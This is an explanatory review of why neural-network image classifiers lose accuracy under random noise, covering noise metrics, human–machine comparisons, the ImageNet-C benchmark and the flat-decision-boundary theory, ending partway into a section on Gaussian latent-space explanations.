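# Why neural networks misclassify images under random noise: the competing explanations and the evidence

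## What random noise does to image classifiers and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The best classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled photographs and match or beat people on clean photographs. Many of them do much worse when the picture contains random noise, the grain that a camera sensor adds in poor light, even when a person can still see at a glance what the picture shows. Researchers have measured this loss of accuracy for about ten years and have offered several explanations.

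### Images, boundaries and noise

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. This count is the input dimension, d. For ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, many networks take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so d is 150,528. Each picture is a point in a space with d axes, and the distance between two pictures is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their numbers.

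The network computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. If someone alters a photograph of a cat little by little until the label changes to "dog", the two scores tie at the moment of change. The decision boundary is the set of all points where the top two classes tie, and the photograph's margin, r, is its distance to the nearest point on that boundary. An adversarial perturbation is the smallest change that reaches the boundary. Finding it requires a search tailored to the particular network, and in practice researchers use the smallest change their search finds, which is usually too small for a person to see.

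Random noise is generated without using any information about the network. Gaussian noise changes every value by an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.1, a mid-grey value of 0.50 might become 0.43 or 0.58, and about one draw in twenty changes it by more than 0.2. Uniform noise of width w adds to each value a number equally likely to fall anywhere between −w and w. Its standard deviation is w/√3, so a width of 0.1 corresponds to a σ of about 0.06. Salt-and-pepper noise, or impulse noise, replaces a fraction p of the values with pure black or pure white, erasing their original content, and leaves the rest unchanged.

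Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so experimenters clip any noisy value that falls outside this range. *ConwayNet* (2026), which proposes a more noise-resistant network, gives the usual recipe for adding Gaussian noise ε to an image x as x̃ = clip(x + ε), followed by rounding to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. For a mid-grey pixel, clipping is negligible when the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1, but it affects about a fifth of draws at σ = 0.38. For a black pixel, it affects half of the draws at any σ. Strong "Gaussian" noise in an experiment is therefore only roughly Gaussian, which matters for theories that assume exactly Gaussian noise.

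The basic measurement is the noise error rate, μ, the fraction of noisy copies that the network misclassifies. If the network mislabels 30 of 1,000 noisy copies of the cat photograph, μ is 3% for that photograph at that σ. Researchers also compute this fraction over a whole test set. Both measurements require a correct label for each noisy copy. Researchers usually assume that the copy keeps the label of the clean original, an assumption that *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) states explicitly. The assumption is safe at σ = 0.1 but much less safe at σ = 1.2, the highest value in *ConwayNet*, where clipping turns about two thirds of mid-grey values into pure black or white.

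### How long the noise is, and how far it reaches

Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a nearly fixed length when d is large. The squared length is the sum of d squared draws, each of which averages σ², so the sum averages σ²d. With thousands of independent draws, the deviations from that average mostly cancel, so the length is close to σ√d. For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54, and nearly every noise vector has a length within 0.2 of that.

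A direction fixed before the noise is drawn, such as the one from the cat photograph straight to the nearest point of the decision boundary, can be described by d numbers uᵢ whose squares add up to 1. The component of the noise along this direction is the sum of the products uᵢεᵢ. Its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared uᵢ, which equals σ². The typical component is therefore 0.1, whatever the dimension. A displacement of length 5.54 typically moves the picture only about 0.1 towards the boundary or, just as often, away from it. The rest of the displacement is in the other 3,071 directions. In a 224 by 224 picture, the same σ gives a length of 38.8, but the typical component is still 0.1.

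If a photograph has a margin of 0.2, an adversarial perturbation of length 0.2 changes its label. Random noise of the same length has a σ of only 0.0036, and its typical component towards the boundary is also 0.0036, far too small to reach it. If the boundary is roughly flat, σ has to rise to around 0.1 before the noise crosses it with any regularity, which makes the noise more than 25 times as long as the adversarial perturbation.

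Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise of σ = 0.04, with a length of about 2.22, to one CIFAR-10 picture. Only 0.21% of the noisy copies received the label "frog", but a search aimed at that label found a perturbation with a length of 0.159 that produced it, about a fourteenth of the length of the noise.

This explains why some researchers call neural networks robust to random noise and others call them fragile, even for the same network at the same σ. Those who call them robust are comparing random noise with adversarial perturbations of the same length, which cause far more errors. Those who call them fragile are comparing accuracy on noisy images with accuracy on clean ones, or with human accuracy.

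It also separates two questions: why random noise causes errors at levels where people make few, and why worst-case perturbations are so much shorter than random ones. The √d fact largely explains the difference in length. It doesn't explain why the boundary lies only 0.2 from a clear photograph of a cat, and if the boundary weren't that close, noise of σ = 0.1 would do little harm.

### The early comparisons with people

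Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 people to sort photographs into ten breeds of dog and gave the same task to three networks. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 40 to 200 on the 0–255 scale of image files, or about 0.16 to 0.78 on a 0–1 scale. They went that high because people were still accurate at 100 in a preliminary test. People and networks did about equally well on clean pictures. People did far better on noisy ones, and they still did better after the experimenters trained the networks further on noisy pictures. The dataset held only 25 training photographs per breed, which weakens this last result.

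In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) compared networks with human observers, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a patterned mask that limits further processing in the brain, and then chose among 16 everyday categories. Uniform noise of width 0.1 lowered the accuracy of VGG-16 from 89.9% to 44.0%, GoogLeNet from 81.7% to 34.0% and AlexNet from 70.0% to 19.3%. The accuracy of the five human observers fell from 80.5% to 75.1%. Lowering human accuracy to 16.8% took a noise width of 0.60, whereas widths between 0.10 and 0.19 were enough to lower the networks to that level.

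People who could no longer make out the object spread their guesses over all 16 categories, whereas each network mostly gave a single answer. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet labelled 92% of all pictures "bottle" and GoogLeNet 86%, while VGG-16 labelled 62.5% of them "dog". These labels did not match the most common categories in the training data, so they were not sensible default guesses.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, extended the work to twelve kinds of distortion and found that the deeper ResNet-152's answers also collapsed onto "bottle". Their noise test was harder than the noise levels alone would indicate, because they turned each picture grey and cut its contrast to 30% before adding the noise. Networks they trained from scratch on noisy pictures beat people on the type of noise used in training but stayed close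 to chance on another type.

### ImageNet-C

By 2018, research groups were using different noise levels and images, so nobody could compare results. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a common test, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities. Three are types of noise: Gaussian, impulse, and shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of photons at a sensor. The others are kinds of blur, weather and digital damage. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) lists the five severities for Gaussian noise as σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. Participants must not train on the test corruptions, according to the benchmark's rules.

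A network's score for one corruption is the sum of its error rates over the five severities divided by the same sum for AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. The mean corruption error is the average of a network's scores over all 15 corruptions.

ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network (one that slides small learned filters across the picture), scored 76.7 overall and 80 on Gaussian noise. It made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean pictures (23.9% against 43.5%), but only 20% fewer under Gaussian noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative score, which subtracts each network's clean error before taking the ratio, to isolate the damage done by the corruption. ResNet-50 scored 105 on this, slightly worse than AlexNet. They called such classifiers "decidedly subhuman",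 though they did not test people on ImageNet-C themselves. Larger networks of a newer design did better: ResNeXt-101 had a relative score of 80.1.

A single score for five severities doesn't show how accuracy falls as noise increases, which a theory has to predict. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, plot the error as σ rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They find that the error grows slowly at low σ, and they fit the full curve with an S-shaped function. Their networks are small and their data are medical tables and handwritten digits, so the shape may not carry over to large photographs.

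### Where things stand in 2025 and 2026

People are no longer generally better than machines at recognizing noisy images. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 networks against 90 observers on 17 sets of altered images, several of them noisy. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets, though people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. More training data helped the networks most. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate every patch to every other, did better than standard convolutional networks when both were trained on about one million images. But convolutional networks trained on 14 million or more did better than a transformer trained on one million.

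In *HOLE*, a paper on visualising what happens inside networks, Athreya and Rosen (2025) added five kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 images and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Their results show that two networks can differ greatly in accuracy under the same noise, and that such figures can easily mislead.

| Noise | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 96.0% |
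| Uniform | 76.0% | 93.0% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 63.0% | 91.5% |
| Speckle (stronger on bright pixels) | 59.0% | 94.5% |
| Poisson (shot) | 10.0% | 89.5% |
| Salt-and-pepper, p = 0.10 | 10.0% | 62.0% |

The transformer's accuracy stays above 89% under four of the five kinds of noise but falls to 62% under salt-and-pepper noise. The ResNet's 10.0% is the accuracy a program would get by giving every picture the same label, since the test set has ten classes of equal size.

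The test used only 200 images, so the ResNet's 63.0% has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. The gap between the networks under Gaussian noise is far larger than that, but its cause is less clear. The transformer was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million images, before its final training on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, whereas the ResNet's final training used 15,000. Given the 2021 results, the earlier training seems at least as likely a cause as the architecture.

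Athreya and Rosen also tested the same transformer on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C, where Gaussian noise reduced its accuracy to 88.7% at severity 1, 75.2% at severity 3 and 68.3% at severity 5. Even the mildest setting brought accuracy below the 91.5% measured at σ = 0.1 in the other test. The order of operations may explain the difference. The transformer takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the small photographs must be enlarged sevenfold in each dimension. CIFAR-10-C images already contain noise before they are enlarged, so each noisy pixel becomes a blotch about seven pixels wide. Noise added after enlargement would stay as fine grain, which averages out much more easily over a patch. Whether or not this is the cause, the 91.5% figure should be reported with a note on how the noise was added.

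Models that combine vision and language still lose accuracy to noise. CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with captions, processes the images in many such systems. In *SwordBench* (2026), its accuracy on ImageNet-C drops visibly from severity 3 under Gaussian noise and from severity 4 under shot noise. These were the only corruptions that caused consistent drops across different versions of the underlying network. *SwordBench* excludes severity 5 on the grounds that the damage often hides the object. This fits poorly with Dodge and Karam's preliminary test, in which people could still tell dog breeds apart at a slightly higher σ, but the exclusion applies to every type of corruption and the pictures were different.

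Full vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words, seem to suffer less. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that a LLaVA model built on CLIP fell from 61.9 to 57.4 on the question-answering test GQA under severity-5 noise. A version with extra training to repair damaged internal signals fell from 63.5 to 60.4. The first model's 4.5-point loss isn't directly comparable with the ResNet's 26.5-point loss, because a model can guess the answers to some questions from the wording alone, and noise in the picture doesn't affect those guesses. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) therefore includes a run with the picture removed, as a floor for comparison.

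Noise can also cause changes that accuracy doesn't show. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at how 13 models spread their confidence over the options of multiple-choice questions. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy, because unstable wrong answers flipped to right ones, while confidence matched correctness less closely. They chose questions on which the models were sensitive to corruption, so the effect is probably smaller on an ordinary test.

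### What an explanation has to account for

Any explanation of noise errors has to fit four observations.

- Small noise is mostly harmless. At σ = 0.04 the CIFAR-10 picture of Ford and colleagues turned into a "frog" about twice in a thousand draws, even though the boundary was only 0.159 away.
- Errors grow with σ, and they grow by degrees. The transformer's slide from 88.7% to 75.2% to 68.3% on CIFAR-10-C is typical, and a theory should be able to say how steep such a slide will be.
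- Severe noise can bring accuracy down to chance. Several networks got there by giving nearly every picture the same label, which a theory about distances to the boundary does not predict by itself.
- Architectures and training methods differ widely at the same σ, and not always in the expected direction. Ford and colleagues found that training a CIFAR-10 network against adversarial perturbations made it more tolerant of Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that the stronger this kind of training was, the more a network suffered from random degradations of many sorts. An argument that applies equally to every classifier cannot explain differences like these without some further ingredient.

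## The flat-boundary explanation

The simplest explanation of noise errors uses only two numbers for each photograph, its distance r from the decision boundary (the margin) and the noise level σ. It treats the nearby boundary as flat, so noise causes an error when it carries the photograph across. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved theorems that make this precise, and Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, extended them to many other kinds of noise. Both groups mainly wanted to compare how much random noise a network tolerates with the tiny adversarial perturbations that fool it. The same geometry also gives the error rate at a fixed noise level, which is easier to start with.

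### The error rate for one flat boundary

A linear classifier with two classes computes a single score for a photograph x, f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of d weights, w·x is the sum of each weight times the matching pixel value, and b is a constant. It labels the photograph "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative, so the boundary is the plane where the score equals zero. The vector w is perpendicular to this plane, and x lies at a distance r = |f(x)|/‖w‖ from it, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w.

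Now add Gaussian noise. Movement parallel to the plane leaves the score unchanged, however far it goes. Only the component perpendicular to the plane counts, and that is a single Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The label changes if the component points towards the plane and is larger than r. The chance of this is

μ = Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function: Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

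For a photograph with a margin of 0.233, noise at σ = 0.1 causes an error only if it moves the photograph at least 2.33 standard deviations toward the boundary, which happens about 1% of the time. At σ = 0.2, the required shift is only 1.17 standard deviations, and the error rate is 12%. The rate is 28% at σ = 0.4 and less than two in a million at σ = 0.05. The formula therefore accounts for both the harmlessness of small noise and the gradual rise in errors as the noise grows, and the margin r alone determines the whole curve.

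The formula also limits the error rate from a single boundary to 50%, because half of the noise points away from the plane no matter how large σ becomes. Networks under heavy noise have much higher error rates.

Part of the reason is that most classifiers have more than two classes. A cat photograph in CIFAR-10 has nine boundaries around it, one for each rival class, and noise can push it across any of them. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the formula for this case. The label stays the same if nine Gaussian numbers, one per boundary, are all below their limits rᵢ/σ, where rᵢ is the distance to boundary i. If all nine boundaries were at a distance of 0.233 and at right angles to one another, the numbers would be independent, and the label would stay the same under noise of σ = 0.4 with a probability of 0.72⁹, or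 about 5%. Han and colleagues found that the numbers are strongly correlated in real networks. Noise that crosses one boundary therefore tends to cross others too, which makes the total error rate lower than it would be if the numbers were independent. Extra boundaries can push accuracy towards chance, but they don't explain why AlexNet labelled nearly every very noisy picture "bottle".

The error rate over a test set is the average of the images' individual error rates, and the images closest to the boundary contribute most of it. A network's average margin is therefore a poor predictor of its error rate under noise. Suppose half of the images have a margin of 0.1 and the other half have a margin of 0.5. At σ = 0.1, the first half has an error rate of 16% and the second half has almost no errors, so the total error rate is 8%. If every image had the average margin of 0.3, the total would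 be 0.13%.

### Random directions and random subspaces

Fawzi and colleagues measured how far they could move from an image in a random direction before the network's label changed, and compared that distance with the margin.

Gaussian noise points in a random direction, so only a small part of it moves an image towards a flat boundary. In d dimensions, noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate has a length of about σ√d, but its component towards the boundary is typically only about σ. If the boundary is a distance r away, the noise therefore needs a length of about r√d to reach it. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so a margin of 0.233 corresponds to a distance of about 13 along a random direction. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is about 388, and the same margin corresponds to a distance of about 90.

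Individual directions vary a lot around this figure. If we can move either way along a random line, about 5% of lines reach the plane within 0.51√d margins, half reach it within 1.5√d, and 10% need more than 8√d. The error rate rises gradually with noise because these distances are so spread out. In CIFAR-10, noise of σ = 0.1 has a length of 5.54, which is 0.43√d margins if the margin is 0.233. Only 1% of directions cross the plane within that length, which matches the error rate from the formula.

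The 2016 analysis also covers perturbations between random and adversarial, which Fawzi and colleagues call semi-random noise. They drew m random directions and looked for the smallest label-changing perturbation that combines only those directions. With m = 1 it is a random direction, and with m = d it is an ordinary adversarial perturbation. A unit vector pointing straight at the boundary has its squared length spread evenly, on average, over all d dimensions, so the part of it within the subspace spanned by the m directions has a squared length of about m/d. The shortest path to the boundary within the subspace follows that part. Each unit of movement along it brings the image about √(m/d) closer to the boundary, so the smallest perturbation has a length of about √(d/m) × r.

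Their first theorem turns this estimate into a guarantee for linear classifiers with L classes. With a probability of at least 1 − 2(L+1)δ, the length lies between √ζ₁ × √(d/m) × r and √ζ₂ × √(d/m) × r. Here δ is a small failure probability that one may choose, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on δ and m but not on the input dimension. At m = 250 and δ = 0.05, √ζ₁ is 0.90 and √ζ₂ is 1.13. At m = 1 they are 0.31 and 33, and the upper value is so large because a random line can run almost parallel to the plane. With 1,000 classes, δ = 0.05 gives no guarantee, but a δ of about 0.00005 gives a 90% guarantee, and at m = 250 the range widens only to between 0.82 and 1.28.

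Because of the square root, an attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the smallest one that changes the network's answer. If the smallest one is invisible, the longer one may be too. To demonstrate this, Fawzi and colleagues built a perturbation entirely out of shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". These patterns span less than half a per cent of the dimensions and aren't random, yet a combination of them changed a network's answer to "pineapple" without visibly changing the photograph.

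### Noise that is not white

White noise is Gaussian noise that has the same strength at every pixel and is independent from pixel to pixel. Franceschi and colleagues studied other kinds of noise. For each kind, they took the smallest amount that raises the error rate for an image to a chosen level, such as 1.5%, and divided it by the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

One family of noise distributions is uniform over all perturbations up to size α, measured by an ℓp norm. The ℓp norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of its absolute values, each raised to the power p. With p = 2, this is Euclidean length. With p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single value, so the noise is uniform with width α. With p = 1, it is the sum of the absolute changes, and a typical draw has a few large changes and many tiny ones. Franceschi and colleagues use this case to model salt-and-pepper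 noise.

For a linear classifier, they proved that the ratio of random to adversarial size is

d^(1/p) × ‖w‖ₚ′ / ‖w‖₂,

up to constants that depend only on the chosen error level. Here p′ is the exponent for which 1/p + 1/p′ = 1. Two facts produce the expression. The smallest adversarial perturbation, measured in the ℓp norm, has size |f(x)|/‖w‖ₚ′. And a random draw of size α has entries of roughly α/d^(1/p), which together change the score by about α‖w‖₂/d^(1/p). Setting that change equal to |f(x)| and dividing by the adversarial size gives the ratio.

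With p = 2 the ratio is √d again. For any other p it depends on how the classifier spreads its weights over the pixels. If the classifier uses only one pixel value, the ratio under uniform noise is 1, because an adversary can only move that value and random noise moves it about as far. If w points in a random direction, the ratio is of order √d for every p above 1, and close to √(2d ln d) for p = 1.

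The second family is Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix Σ, a table of the noise variance at each pixel and of how far the noise at each pair of pixels rises and falls together. Franceschi and colleagues scale Σ so that the variances add up to 1 and then multiply the noise by α. The matrix √Σ, whose square is Σ, turns white noise into noise with this covariance. The change in the score is again a single Gaussian number, with standard deviation α‖√Σ w‖, and the label flips when it exceeds |f(x)| = ‖w‖r in the direction of the boundary. The error rate is therefore

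μ = Φ(−(r/α) × ‖w‖/‖√Σ w‖).

The factor ‖w‖/‖√Σ w‖ replaces √d. Its denominator measures how much of the noise lies along w, the only direction that affects the classification. For white noise the factor equals √d, and since σ = α/√d, the formula reduces to Φ(−r/σ). If all the noise lies along w, the factor is 1, and random noise only has to be about as large as an adversarial perturbation to cause an error. If none of the noise lies along w, the factor is infinite, and noise of any strength leaves the classification unchanged.

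Most noise lies between these extremes, and the factor for it is still about √d. If the noise is confined to m pixel values, each receives a variance of 1/m instead of 1/d. But a typical w has only m/d of its squared length on those values, so the two effects cancel. The choice of pixel values matters only if it is related to which ones the classifier relies on.

The explanation also applies to non-Gaussian noise. Han and colleagues point out that the change in the score is a sum of thousands of small independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of each contribution, as long as no small group of them dominates. Uniform and Gaussian noise with the same σ should therefore cause about the same number of errors.

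### Boundaries that bend

A network's boundary is curved, so the theorems need a condition that keeps it close to a plane. For the 2016 condition, Fawzi and colleagues use balls to measure how sharply the boundary bends. At each point on the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and fits inside the region of one class, do the same for the other class, and keep the smaller radius. They define the curvature κ as 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. A plane has room for balls of any size, so its curvature is 0. If the boundary consists of well-separated spheres of radius R, the curvature is 1/R. The definition applies to two classes at a time because the full boundary has sharp corners where three classes meet, even in a linear classifier.

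Their second theorem assumes that κr is at most 0.2 × m/(ζ₂d). The smallest perturbation in a random m-dimensional subspace then lies, with a probability of at least 1 − 4δ, between

(1 − 0.625 × κrζ₂d/m) × √ζ₁ × √(d/m) × r

and

(1 + 2.25 × κrζ₂d/m) × √ζ₂ × √(d/m) × r.

The two brackets equal 0.875 and 1.45 at the largest curvature the condition allows. With those values, the result extends to many classes if the boundary with every nearby class meets the condition.

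The product κrd/m reflects how far the boundary curves away from its tangent plane, relative to the margin r. A search within the subspace moves the image sideways by about √(d/m) × r before reaching the boundary. Over a sideways distance s, a surface of curvature κ departs from its tangent plane by about κs²/2, which here is κr²d/(2m). This is a fraction κrd/(2m) of the margin, and the flat approximation is good while that fraction is small. The sideways movement is longest when m = 1, so the condition is hardest to meet for purely random noise, where the balls need a radius of at least 5d times the margin.

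Franceschi and colleagues replaced the balls with a condition they call locally approximately flat, which has two parameters, γ and η. For an image x with margin r, the condition uses the plane tangent to the boundary at the point nearest x, and two planes parallel to it, one closer to the image by γr and one further away by γr. The classifier is (γ, η)-locally approximately flat at x if, within a distance η of x, every point on the image's side of the nearer plane has the image's label and every point beyond the further plane has a different label. The boundary can have any shape between the two planes. If γ = 0, the boundary is exactly flat within the distance η, and if η is also infinite, the classifier is linear.

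This condition suits neural networks better in some ways. It applies only around the point nearest to each image. It also allows kinks, which matter because many networks are built from flat pieces joined at angles. The results still hold if the condition fails on a small fraction of the noise.

Under this condition, the 2018 bounds for linear classifiers carry over to networks almost unchanged. The gradient of the score at the nearest boundary point replaces w, the lower bound is multiplied by 1 − γ, and the upper bound is multiplied by 1 + γ. The Gaussian version also shifts the error level slightly to allow for the rare draw that is too long. For the image with a margin of 0.233, γ = 0.1 puts the two planes at distances of 0.210 and 0.256. At σ = 0.1, the error rate must then lie between about 0.5% and 1.8%, provided that η is large enough to contain the noise. In CIFAR-10 that means an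 η of about 5.5, or 24 times the margin, so the "local" condition has to cover a large region.

### Tests on trained networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(d/m) law on four networks. For 1,000 images per network, they searched for the smallest adversarial perturbation in the whole space and in a random subspace. They then divided the measured ratio of the two lengths by the predicted ratio, so a perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over images for three subspace sizes.

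| Network and images | m/d = 1/4 | m/d = 1/16 | m/d = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

At m/d = 1 the ratio is 1.00 by construction, and the averages stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 across all the smaller subspaces tested. The large spread for MNIST is also roughly what we would expect from a flat boundary. MNIST images have 784 values, so 1/100 of the dimensions is about eight, and drawing eight directions at random is enough to produce a standard deviation of about 0.33. For the ImageNet networks, m is about 1,500, and chance accounts for only about 0.02 of the spread. The rest of the spread and the 4% excess in the average are small,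 and must come from curvature, the other classes or imperfect searches.

The experiment leaves a gap in the evidence on noise errors. Its smallest subspace for ImageNet had about 1,500 dimensions, but random noise corresponds to m = 1, where the theory requires the boundary to be flattest. For m = 1, the 2016 paper offers illustrations. In one, random noise, a perturbation from a ten-dimensional subspace and an adversarial perturbation all change VGG-F's label from "cauliflower" to "artichoke", and only the random noise is plainly visible. Others plot slices of the boundary through an image, and the boundary looks nearly straight except at the corners between classes.

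Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, an unconnected group, have since tested the law for subspaces in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023). They fixed the size of the perturbation and measured how often a standard attack succeeded within random subspaces. If the law holds, the success rate depends only on the size multiplied by √(m/d), so curves of success rate against that product should coincide for different subspaces. The curves very nearly coincided for a small network on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images. When the group limited the largest change to any pixel value instead of the Euclidean length, the curves coincided after the size was multiplied by m/d, as they would for a linear classifier. The agreement was less close for the ℓ1 norm. These experiments again searched for the worst perturbation in a subspace, so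 they support the flat picture of the boundary but don't measure errors under random noise.

Franceschi and colleagues first trained a linear classifier to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and measured how much noise each of 1,000 test images tolerated before 1.5% of its noisy copies changed label. They compared the results with the estimate ζ₀ × cₚ × √d × (smallest adversarial perturbation), where cₚ is derived from theory for each ℓp norm and ζ₀ is a fitted constant, and found that ζ₀ = 0.72 fitted well. They then applied the estimate, with the same constant, to VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images. It predicted the tolerated noise accurately for every p they tried, even though VGG-19 is far from linear and the constant came from a different classifier and different images.

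The test is better evidence for the scale, √d times the margin, than for the exact value of the constant ζ₀ that multiplies it. For a flat boundary with a random orientation, the one-plane formula gives ζ₀ = 0.65 for p = 2 and 1.13 for p = ∞. A single value for all p is therefore a compromise, unless the classifier's weights happen to be distributed in a way that offsets the difference.

Rounding provides a more practical test. Storing an image with fewer brightness levels changes each value by up to half a step, and engineers often treat that change as uniform noise. By the estimate, the largest step that should leave the label unchanged is about 0.81 × √d times the smallest adversarial change per pixel value. If an adversary can fool VGG-19 by changing every value by 0.1 on the 0–255 scale, rounding the same image to eight levels, or 3 bits, should still not change its label. Franceschi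 and colleagues computed the number of bits that VGG-19 needed for 8,000 ImageNet images, and the prediction approximated the results well. Most images could be reduced to about 3 bits without a change of label, despite visible damage. The rounding method chose levels to suit each image and scattered the errors to make the image look better, so the errors weren't quite the independent uniform noise that the theory assumes.

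In their hardest test, Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to nearly white pixels, with a larger variance on brighter ones. In images with few such pixels, all the noise fell on a handful of places. The cancellation described above implies that this should hardly matter, and that at an error level of 15% the ratio of tolerated noise to margin should lie between ½√d and 2√d. Over 30,000 ImageNet images, VGG-19 roughly kept within that range, but for images with a lot of white the ratio sometimes exceeded the upper limit, meaning that the network tolerated more noise than predicted. They suggest that white areas are often background, so the noise is related to the direction of the boundary. If VGG-19 gives little weight to the background, ‖√Σ w‖ is small, so the general formula predicts this kind of deviation and only the assumption of a typical w fails.

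Han and colleagues tested the error rate most directly. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they counted how many of 10,000 noisy copies of each image kept their label. They compared this fraction with the prediction of the many-class version of the formula, using flat boundaries calculated from the network's scores and gradients at the clean image. The two agreed closely at small σ, but the gap widened as σ grew. Averaging the scores and gradients over a few noisy copies gave better predictions. Noise errors therefore depend on the plane that fits the region where the noisy copies land, which the slope at the clean image only approximates. The formula stayed accurate up to a larger σ in networks trained to have small gradients.

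These results fit a 2020 survey, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues), which describes a network as behaving much like a linear classifier along most random directions, with strong curvature along a few. Two of the three 2016 authors also co-wrote the survey. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that the distance to the boundary rises smoothly along successive axes, starting from the closest point, so many boundary points are only a little further away than the nearest one.

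### Where the margin comes from

Every result so far takes the margin as given. The theorems of 2016 and 2018 concern the ratio between random and adversarial perturbations. That ratio would stay the same if all the margins were ten times as large, but noise would then almost never cause errors. With a margin of 2.33 instead of 0.233, noise of σ = 0.1 would have to reach 23 standard deviations to cause one.

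The input dimension can't explain noise errors either, because the error rate, Φ(−r/σ), doesn't depend on it. Fawzi and colleagues call the √d factor a "blessing of dimensionality" because it lets a classifier withstand long noise vectors even when the boundary is close.

Later work in the same tradition still requires the distribution of margins to be measured on the network. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) derives a lower bound on the share of images whose label an attacker can change with perturbations of a given length in a chosen subspace. The bound is the share of images whose margin is below that length times an alignment factor, minus small corrections. The factor is about √(k/d) for a random subspace of k dimensions, in line with the 2016 law, and can be much larger for a subspace built from the network's gradients.

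Dohmatob and colleagues cite proofs that margins are small, of order 1 when the images have length of order √d, but those proofs are about untrained networks with random weights. For trained networks, they rely on experiments that found margins of the same order. Neither the proofs nor the experiments rule out a training method that moves the boundary much further from the images.

Adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images made to fool it, places the boundary further from most images, according to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues. If the flat-boundary explanation is right, noise errors should then fall, as they did for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Ford and colleagues. Results from Han and colleagues hint at which images lie close to the boundary. The CIFAR-10 images they found most vulnerable to noise tend to have neutral colours and an object that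 resembles its background, while the least vulnerable are bright and high in contrast. Images of frogs withstood noise better than images of aeroplanes. These results do not explain why ordinary training puts the boundary so close to photographs that a person finds easy. A boundary 0.2 away sorts clean photographs as accurately as one 5 away, so accuracy on them gives no reason to prefer either distance.

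## The Gaussian latent space explanation

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proposes that small margins come from the distribution of images, not from anything specific to neural networks. It assumes that a smooth generative model produces images from Gaussian inputs. Under that assumption, every possible classifier must have a label change close to most images.

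### Images from random numbers

A generative model makes an image from k random numbers, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These numbers form the latent vector z, which a function g turns into an image g(z) with d pixel values. The latent space is the set of all possible z, and its dimension k is usually much smaller than d. The model in the 2018 experiments has k = 100 and produces images with thousands of pixel values.

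In a good generative model, a small change in z makes a small change in the image, such as tilting a digit a little further or darkening the background. Researchers often check this by moving z along a straight line and seeing whether the image changes gradually.

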